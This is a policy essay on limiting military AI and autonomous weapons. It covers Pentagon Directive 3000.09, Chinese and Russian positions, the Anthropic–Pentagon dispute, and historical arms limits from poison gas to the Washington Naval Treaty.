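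The absence of the great powers is the biggest weakness in the case for a universal treaty. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in the summer that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss still saw broad agreement on three principles: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. Geiss wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

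That agreement is real but limited. Russia and Austria can both say that humanitarian law applies and still disagree over whether it permits a particular weapon to search for human targets.

### Voluntary declarations

Legal force does not seem to be the only obstacle, because voluntary texts have also lost support after early success. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, where China and the United States endorsed a joint declaration. At Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined, Hiebert reports.

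The United States also launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, test them properly and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

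In the November working paper, the United States told the CCW that it preferred voluntary rules because they were flexible and quick. That argument is harder to accept fully because Washington had turned down a set of voluntary rules in Spain nine months earlier. It may have disliked the content, which drew on a commission's proposals for human responsibility at every stage from design to use. Even so, making a text non-binding is evidently not enough to win American support.

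### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules could also negotiate them without Russia and the United States. Governments never agreed to ban anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions within the CCW, so willing ones negotiated those bans elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. In November, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" of this kind for autonomous weapons. The General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by majority. In December 2016 it voted to convene talks on banning nuclear weapons, and the talks took place the following year.

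A smaller group of states could agree on a stronger treaty sooner, including the bans on unpredictable weapons and on targeting people that the CCW experts left out. But the major military powers might not join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

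So such a treaty would not bind the countries that are racing, or make them react less strongly to one another. It might still affect them by reducing their arms exports. Suppose an American company sells 10,000 drones a year of a type the treaty forbids, 7,000 to American forces and 3,000 to allies. If every ally joined, output would fall by 30 per cent. With fixed costs of $30 million a year, the fixed cost per drone would rise from $3,000 to about $4,300. The drones would become somewhat more expensive for American forces, but a government worried about China would probably keep buying them.

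A ban might also constrain countries that reject it through their alliances. Belgium, one of the seven states behind the push for a protocol, hosts NATO's headquarters. If it joined a ban that the United States rejected, the two armies would have to decide which weapons American forces could use in joint operations. Washington might accept limits on those operations or press Belgium for an exemption. Even if it accepted limits, they would apply only to operations alongside Belgian forces, and the United States could keep buying the same weapons for a war over Taiwan.

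## What do the United States, China and Russia permit now?

Until states agree on a treaty, only the law of armed conflict and each government's own rules limit how its forces use autonomous weapons. The United States publishes its rules. China and Russia have mostly published diplomatic statements, which describe the weapons the two governments object to but not how their armed forces decide what to build. None of the three countries has ruled out weapons that choose their own targets.

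### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, bans no type of autonomous weapon. Its main effect is to decide which ones need approval from the top. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), officials work through four questions:

1. Does the directive apply? It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon, so decision-support systems fall outside it.
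2. Can the weapon choose its own targets in any of its modes? If not, it is semi-autonomous and goes through ordinary procurement.
3. If it can, is it exempt? Two exemptions are for defence. One covers weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, and the other covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or ships. In both cases an operator must be able to step in, and the weapon may select only equipment, such as missiles, and not people. A third exemption covers non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without striking it.
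4. If it is not exempt, have senior officials approved it? They must do so before formal development and again before troops receive it.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first, and its acquisition chief for the second. In the first review, the three officials look at the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, they want evidence that the weapon worked in realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and that its operators understand what it can and cannot do.

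Applied to some of the weapons already discussed, the rules give these results:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a crewed warship | No | Supervised defence against missiles |
| Drone that can only follow a tank its operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The same drone after an update lets it search for another tank | Yes | New autonomous mode |
| Drones released to attack any soldiers in an area | Yes | They choose their own targets, who are people |
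| Software that ranks targets for a person to approve | No | Not a weapon |

The third row matters most for the arms race because a software update can turn an exempt weapon into one that needs approval. The directive therefore forbids field commanders from making such a change on their own.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the words "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add them, although people often take the requirement to mean that a person must approve each target.

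An officer can exercise judgment earlier, for example by deciding to release a weapon against tanks in a particular valley for one hour. The weapon must then finish its attacks within the time and area the officer intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching its functions off. But nobody has to watch it throughout, and the directive sets no maximum time or area.

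The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, though the weapon must still comply with the law of war.

Opinions differ on how restrictive these rules are. CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had mainly turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without major new limits on development. The public cannot judge the review by its results, or even tell whether it has rejected weapons or never met. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked whether any weapon had ever gone through the review, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

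### The January 2026 order

The definitions were apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had changed the surrounding policy on 9 January, when he signed a strategy memorandum ordering the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force.

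Hegseth reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.) The order set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another is developing AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. The department must also be able to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

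The order does not mention Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing, but Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is Pentagon policy, not an act of Congress, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. It is not publicly known whether the board has done so.

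The Pentagon could not easily follow both the 30-day schedule and the directive if a new language model became part of an autonomous weapon. Each replacement model would require another round of testing, and a large enough change in the weapon's algorithms or targets would require a new senior review. This conflict matters less for most new models, which will do office and planning work.

Pressure to move faster has continued. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president gave a similar instruction in June. An internal memo reported on 2 December gives near-term deadlines for setting up Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

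### China

China's position comes mainly from two papers. In a position paper of December 2021 on military AI, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. A working paper for the CCW in July 2022 went further and divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, building on the narrow definition China had offered in 2018. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

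- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the situation or target.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, hardly any weapon qualifies. The drones that attacked soldiers near Bakhmut would not count as unacceptable if they could not teach themselves new abilities. Nor would swarms that coordinate attacks without human input, which American officials say China is developing, if a commander could call them off.

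China describes an acceptable weapon as one that may be highly autonomous but stays under human control, obeys humanitarian law and can be stopped at any time. A drone cut off by jamming fails this test because it cannot receive an order to stop. But it counts as unacceptable only if it also kills indiscriminately and learns in unexpected ways. China's paper does not say what armies should do with weapons that fit neither category, though drones that can operate without a link are the kind armies most want.

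China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know who in the People's Liberation Army must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, or whether the five features affect the decision. Chinese commanders may have stricter rules than the papers suggest, or they may have no rules at all.

### Russia

Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, according to its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on states' positions. It argues that direct control by an operator need not be the only method. A state could instead limit a weapon's targets, operating time or area, make it more reliable, or keep the ability to switch it off. Most of these measures also appear in Directive 3000.09 and in the Geneva drafts, but Russia treats them as optional.

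Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also leaves a lot out. It covers only fully autonomous uncrewed machines, "other than ordnance", that carry out missions without any involvement by an operator. The Lancet destroys itself by diving into its target, so Russia could call it ordnance and exclude it, even in a version that picks the target itself. And because an operator launches almost every weapon, Russia could argue that most others also fall outside the definition.

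Like China, Russia has no public procedure showing how its armed forces apply its stated policies. Its conduct in Ukraine is better evidence of what it permits than its policy documents are.

### A limit set by a supplier

In the United States, the most public attempt this year to restrict a military use of AI came from the company Anthropic, whose language model, Claude, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

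In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January order then extended that condition to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

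American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy only requires some of them to pass a review. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", as Anthropic was asked to do, therefore lets the Pentagon decide whether a weapon is reliable enough.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon exclude companies whose products might endanger military systems. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

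The Pentagon's case is about who should control a weapon in wartime. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its rules only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. He also cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the one in January that captured Venezuela's president. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

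Anthropic replied that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation, and offered to help replace Claude if the department preferred another supplier. The record supports Anthropic against the narrower claim of sabotage. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract draft, saying "we are very close here".

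Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had subversion in mind, not a company that openly states its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

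Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

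Other suppliers were ready to replace Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company that many of them had never raised its concerns. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the Pentagon's existing plan to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the terms included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". On autonomous weapons, at least, the condition Altman described is weaker than Anthropic's, because an officer can be responsible for releasing a weapon that then picks its own targets, as Directive 3000.09 already allows.

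A supplier's refusal can therefore delay the Pentagon but probably not stop it, as long as competitors will sell something similar. Even a complete victory in court would not change this. The California judge, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A refusal would have more effect if all the leading companies refused together, or if the company refusing had a model the others could not match. It would also matter more for weapons that depend on large language models than for a drone whose small onboard program only has to recognise a tank.

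### Can one country hold back alone?

A country that restricts itself faces the same problem as Anthropic, except that its rival is an enemy rather than a competitor. If the United States required a person to approve every target and China did not, Chinese weapons could react faster in a crisis and keep fighting when jamming cut their radio links. If the United States published the restriction, China would also know that American drones could not attack without a link, and would buy more jammers. The United States could not catch up quickly if it lifted the restriction, because armies need months or years to test such weapons and train with them.

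Amodei's point about reliability counts against this. An army loses little by giving up a weapon that often attacks the wrong thing, even if its rival keeps it.

Suppose an army sends 100 drones against enemy tanks, and jamming leaves 40 of them with a working link. If a person approves each target and half of those 40 drones hit, the army destroys 20 tanks. Without the approval step, all 100 drones can attack, but they make more mistakes, destroying 30 enemy tanks and 5 of the army's own. Removing approval therefore adds 10 kills and 5 losses. A commander who values one friendly tank at more than two enemy tanks would keep the approval step, whatever the other side did. If weaker jamming left 70 links working, the approved attacks would destroy 35 enemy tanks, more than the autonomous drones would, without destroying any friendly ones.

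Better software makes the approval step harder to justify. If it cuts friendly losses from 5 tanks to 1, dropping the step gains 10 kills for 1 loss. A limit based on unreliability may therefore last only until the next version of the software. Anthropic objected based on what Claude could safely do at present, so on this ground it would have to reconsider as its models improved.

The argument also depends on armies suffering from their weapons' mistakes. An army does suffer when its weapons hit its own tanks. But if the five vehicles were buses, the losses would fall on civilians, and a ruthless commander might ignore them. A mistake could also turn a border incident into a war, and the unit that made it would suffer only a small part of the harm. Self-interest will lead armies to avoid some unreliable weapons, but it gives them the least reason to prevent the mistakes that most worry outsiders.

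Directive 3000.09 is an example of one country restricting itself. Since 2012 the United States has required a senior review that neither China nor Russia is known to match, and by 2025 the Pentagon thought China's combat drones were ahead of its own. The directive is hard to blame for that, because Replicator's troubles had other causes, China has far more factories, and a remotely piloted drone needs no senior review. The review seems to impose little burden, partly because the directive forbids little and the Pentagon can waive the review in an emergency.

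But restraint does little to reassure a rival if a government can secretly drop it. Planners in Beijing can read the directive, but they cannot see what the reviewers reject or whether anyone has waived the review. They can also read Hegseth's order. A prudent planner would prepare for the weapons the United States could field in a war, including those the waiver would let it field without review.

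## Did limits on the use of earlier weapons hold, and did they slow building?

A government that restrains itself in peacetime can't easily prove to a rival that it will do the same in a war. States have therefore tried to set limits together, and since the late nineteenth century they have agreed to rules on the use of poison gas, submarines, bombers and lasers. Whether they kept these rules is a separate question from whether they built fewer of the weapons.

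| Limit | Did states keep it? | Did they build less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 declaration on gas shells | No | No |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas | Mostly, between powers that could retaliate | No, the major powers stockpiled gas |
| Rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships | Only for short periods | No sign of it |
| Rules against bombing cities | Partly, between Britain and Germany, until August 1940 | No |
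| 1995 ban on blinding lasers | Yes, so far | Probably |
| 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, a possession limit | Broadly, until it lapsed in 1936 | Yes for battleships, no for cruisers |

Governments wrote most of these rules to reduce suffering. Only the naval treaty had slowing an arms race as its main purpose.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain the mixed record by whether states wanted a limit (desirability) and whether it could work (feasibility). A limit is desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Most states have given up gas, but nuclear-armed states have kept their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because they are so useful.

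Feasibility depends on four things:

- Clarity, meaning that both sides know what the rule forbids. "No gas" is clear, but a rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.
- Ability to comply. Governments have imperfect control over their forces, and a navigator's mistake can break a rule against bombing cities.
- Ability to verify. This need not involve inspectors. Washington and Moscow used their own satellites to check the missile limits of 1972, although a dispute over inspections kept underground explosions out of the 1963 nuclear test ban.
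- The number of states needed. During the Cold War, two superpowers could settle many questions between themselves.

Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have broken binding treaties in wartime and complied with voluntary arrangements, such as the one restricting missile exports. If they are right, the long argument in Geneva over a binding instrument is about one of the less important features of a limit.

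The framework explains the past better than it predicts the future. Military value and horror can't be measured on a common scale, and an army may not know how useful a weapon is until it has fought with it, as with gas.

### Gas in two world wars

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed in *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The declaration did not cover gas released in other ways, and it stopped applying if a state outside the agreement joined the war.

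On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the Allied lines, injuring or killing about 6,000 French soldiers. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the 1899 Hague declaration banned only gas projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, accept that this was technically correct. But Germany had already fired gas shells twice, though the chemicals did not work, so a tighter text might not have stopped it.

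Britain released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and both sides were soon openly breaching the declaration by firing gas from artillery. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. The declaration had neither held nor slowed the building of gas weapons. Germany had been desperate to break the stalemate and had not yet known how little gas would achieve. It had also feared that France would use gas first, and false reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

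Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. Soldiers with protective equipment usually survived it. When states agreed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, they had a much better idea of the military value of gas than before the war.

The Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of all poison gas and of bacteriological weapons, but states could still make and store them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the treaty worked like a contract. The parties made their promises to one another, so if one used gas, its victim could reply with gas, and states that had not joined had no protection. Many governments spelled out these conditions when they ratified. The American non-profit NTI describes the result as a no-first-use agreement.

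Negotiators had also considered limiting the production of gas, but many of the gases had ordinary industrial uses, which made their manufacture harder to restrict than that of guns. In 1920, military officers advising the League of Nations also argued that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war. At the 1925 conference, the United States proposed restricting exports of gas instead. Countries without a large chemical industry objected because they would lose their supply while the producers kept theirs. The countries agreed only to ban the use of gas.

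The Protocol's main test came in the Second World War, when Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. None of them used it on the battlefield to any significant extent. Germany used gas to murder people in the Holocaust, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

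Legal obligation cannot explain all of this restraint. The United States had not ratified the Protocol when the war ended, and in 1949 the Senate sent it back to the president, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and American planners considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each side held its gas in reserve to deter the other, knowing that using it would bring retaliation and little military advantage.

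The 1925 ban on using poison gas in war largely held between the major powers, but they built large stocks of gas anyway. Nobody knows how much more they would have made without the ban.

### Submarines and bombers

The rules for submarines came from an age of surface warships. A warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and sometimes sink it, but had to give a warning and get the crew to safety first. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

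German submarines mostly followed these rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their crews to fire on any submarine that was clearly chasing them with hostile intent. In early 1915, after Germany declared it would sink ships around Britain without warning, the United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not follow the rule effectively.

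In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to limit its submarine attacks again later that year, but it abandoned those limits in January 1917.

States nevertheless reaffirmed the old rules on submarine warfare in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to follow them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, then loosened the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. There is no sign that the rules led any navy to build fewer submarines. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain had proposed banning submarines altogether, but France and others replied that the problem was how navies used them.

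Air attack had a similar history. In 1899 *Declaration (IV,1)* of the Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. In 1907 states renewed the ban and forbade bombarding "undefended" towns. Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship in the first weeks of the First World War, and both sides went on to bomb cities.

When the Second World War began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, claiming that the law protected only undefended cities, and Poland could do little to retaliate.

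Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. At first, each side tried to hit only military targets. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths, about thirty times the true number, and Britain began attacking oil plants, railways and factories in German cities. Its bombers were so inaccurate that they also hit the surrounding streets. On 24 August, German bombers that had lost their way at night hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides gave up the restraint that had already been weakening for three months.

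Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers between the wars, when many strategists believed that no defence could stop enemy bombers. A rule against bombing civilians gave Britain little reason to buy fewer, because the same aircraft could attack lawful targets.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from such cases that complete bans generally hold better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Thomas Schelling had offered a reason, which is that enemies who can barely communicate need a limit both would choose without discussing it. "No gas" is such a limit, and any use of gas plainly breaks it. With bombing, by contrast, each side could believe it was only responding to the other's last escalation.

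### Morrow's study of 48 wars

The political scientist James Morrow measured compliance on a larger scale. His study covers 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, according to Lamberth and Scharre. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) says he and his assistants rated each side's conduct towards each of its enemies on nine subjects, including gas, bombing and the treatment of prisoners. The ratings had four levels, from full compliance to none. Of 947 ratings, excluding most of those that relied on default assumptions, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent showed none.

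Limits on gas held best, and those on the treatment of civilians held worst. Limits on conduct at sea and bombing held fairly well, better than those on the treatment of prisoners and the wounded. This fits poorly with the view that complete bans hold better than conditional limits, since the rules on submarines and bombing had many conditions.

Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner. A pilot or a ship's captain can break the rules on bombing or war at sea, but a soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it. When individuals often break a rule on their own, the enemy can't easily tell whether the government has decided to abandon it, and a cycle of revenge can begin.

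Both explanations may be partly right. Lamberth and Scharre rely heavily on the world wars, when the pressure to escalate was extreme, while Morrow's averages also include many smaller wars. Morrow may overstate how well the limits on gas held, because he assumed that any state could have made chemical weapons and counted a lack of reported use as compliance. His explanation suggests that a forbidden mode on an AI weapon would be easier to control if only headquarters, rather than every operator, could unlock it.

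He also found strong evidence that each side's conduct depended on the other's. In over 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five in six chance of committing one within five days. These later violations were not necessarily all meant as retaliation, and they often differed in scale from the original.

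Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests that legal acceptance matters more than Lamberth and Scharre allow. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) also found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. The two sides' combined compliance was worst when only one had ratified. That is discouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia, China and the United States refuse to join.

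### A rule that relies on stockpiles

If fear of retaliation keeps states from using a weapon, each of them has a reason to own it. The 1925 Protocol worked best for countries that had their own gas, so a country that trusted the rule and made no gas was taking a risk. In principle it could have threatened some other punishment, but Morrow found little sign that states regularly answered a violation of one rule by breaking a different one.

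Such a rule can even increase building, as an invented example shows. Suppose that using gas first would be worth 20 units to an attacker, and that every 1,000 tons in the defender's stores could do 2 units of damage in return. The defender needs more than 10,000 tons to deter the attack. If the attacker then buys better masks that halve the damage, the defender needs more than 20,000 tons. Both sides could follow the rule while one buys masks and the other doubles its stock.

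A state that keeps a weapon only for retaliation can stop building once it has enough, while a state that plans to fight with it has to replace everything it fires. In the First World War, that meant replacing tens of millions of shells. A limit on use may therefore keep stocks smaller than they would otherwise have been, even as they grow.

This is a serious problem for proposals to restrict combat uses of AI. If the United States and China agreed never to let drones choose human targets, each might still develop the software to do so and keep it ready in case the other broke the agreement. Unlike gas, the drones would not have to sit in storage, because they could still carry out permitted attacks. The agreement could save many lives in a war without reducing the number of drones either country buys.

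### When a limit on use also cut building

The best example of a limit that held is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids the use of lasers built specifically to blind people permanently, even if they also have other uses in combat. It sets no limit on a laser's power, and armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban a success so far. No major army is known to have built up a large stock of the banned weapons, although nobody can say how many would have wanted one without the ban.

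Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it for defence. When blinding lasers were banned in 1995, no army depended on them, and no large group of officers or manufacturers had built careers or factories around them. But the 1899 gas declaration also came early, and it failed. Both bans defined the weapon by its purpose, a method Lamberth and Scharre recommend because it avoids predicting technical details.

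The gas declaration covered only shells with the "sole object" of spreading gas, while the laser protocol also covers weapons for which blinding is just one function. This difference mattered, but how badly armies wanted each weapon probably mattered more. Gas seemed to offer a way out of the trenches, whereas dazzlers could already do much of what a blinding laser would do. An army can also retaliate against blinding lasers with ordinary weapons, so it does not need its own lasers for that purpose.

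A limit on use reduces production only if the forbidden use is the main reason to buy the weapon. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has largely held on the battlefield, where ordinary bullets are a good substitute, but factories still make expanding bullets for police forces and hunters.

The ban on using gas helped to end most stockpiling, but only after several decades. Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with laying the foundations for the conventions of 1972 and 1993, which banned the possession of biological and chemical weapons. By 2022, governments had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared chemical stocks under international inspection. Some members seriously violated the conventions. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme as it joined the 1972 convention, and Syria used gas before and after joining the 1993 one. Still, declared stocks fell far more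 under the 1993 ban on possession than under the 1925 ban on use.

### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited possession from the start. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers that each could own. Britain and the United States received equal shares, and Japan received three-fifths as much as either. The five powers also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped many ships, some half-built.

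The treaty had several advantages over a rule on wartime use. Only five states had to agree to it, and they had to follow it in peacetime, when compliance did not risk losing a battle. It contained no inspection system, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch. Governments short of money after the First World War might have built fewer ships anyway, but the treaty assured each of them that its rivals would also cut back.

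The limits lasted 14 years. Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, left the talks on renewing them that began in 1935. While the limits were in force, some of the competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and all five powers built cruisers close to those limits. A conference in 1927 tried to restrict cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, and failed. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits for all three types in 1930.

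The treaty also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers, because it allowed them to convert some of the large warships they would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A cap on one class of autonomous drone could likewise move money into another class, and negotiators might not know which would matter more in a war.

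## Which combat uses could be restricted, and at what cost?

AI is too widespread for governments to ban from their armed forces altogether, so anyone who wants limits has to choose particular uses. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla suggests that people should keep making the decisions about attacks with weapons of mass destruction, strategic bombing of civilian infrastructure (striking an enemy's homeland rather than supporting troops in battle), and perhaps attacks on satellites. He would still let machines act alone in defence, for example to protect computer networks from hackers or fleets from armed drones. He also welcomes AI in supporting jobs, such as predicting when an aircraft will need repairs.

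Arquilla starts from *Magnifica Humanitas*, the May 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV opposed lethal weapons that leave people out of the decision. But Arquilla would restrict far fewer uses than the pope's position implies. He admires Ukraine's partly autonomous drones and thinks the most important use of AI in air power is to support troops and ships in battle. His limits would therefore not affect most of the drones and uncrewed jets that the Pentagon is trying to buy.

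He also thinks that states have to act together, because rivals would exploit any country that slowed its most advanced AI on its own. Rivals would also exploit a country that gave up a valuable combat use on its own. Brookings, an American research organisation, argues that limits on military AI will last only if both sides accept a method for choosing what to limit. One such method is to compare the military value that states would give up under each limit with the danger they would avoid.

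### Weapons that attack people

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Few civilian vehicles look like tanks, but soldiers differ from civilians mainly in clothing, equipment and behaviour. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and they may look like soldiers who are still fighting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons using AI to choose targets are unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. In a village where farmers carry rifles, such a weapon might mistake the farmers for soldiers and kill many of them.

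An army that accepted the ban could no longer release drones into an area to hunt for soldiers, as Ukraine reportedly did near Bakhmut. That ability is most useful to an army that has few drone operators and faces heavy jamming. A drone could still finish an attack on a soldier whom its operator had marked before the link failed. The army could also keep its remotely piloted drones and its autonomous weapons against tanks, even though tanks have people inside.

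Some cases are harder. Suppose an operator marks a soldier, the soldier runs into a house, and three people come out. If the software picks one of them to follow, it has arguably selected a new target. An army could also design a drone to search for rifles, which are military objects, and then say that the drone does not target people. So the ban would need to cover weapons that find people by what they carry.

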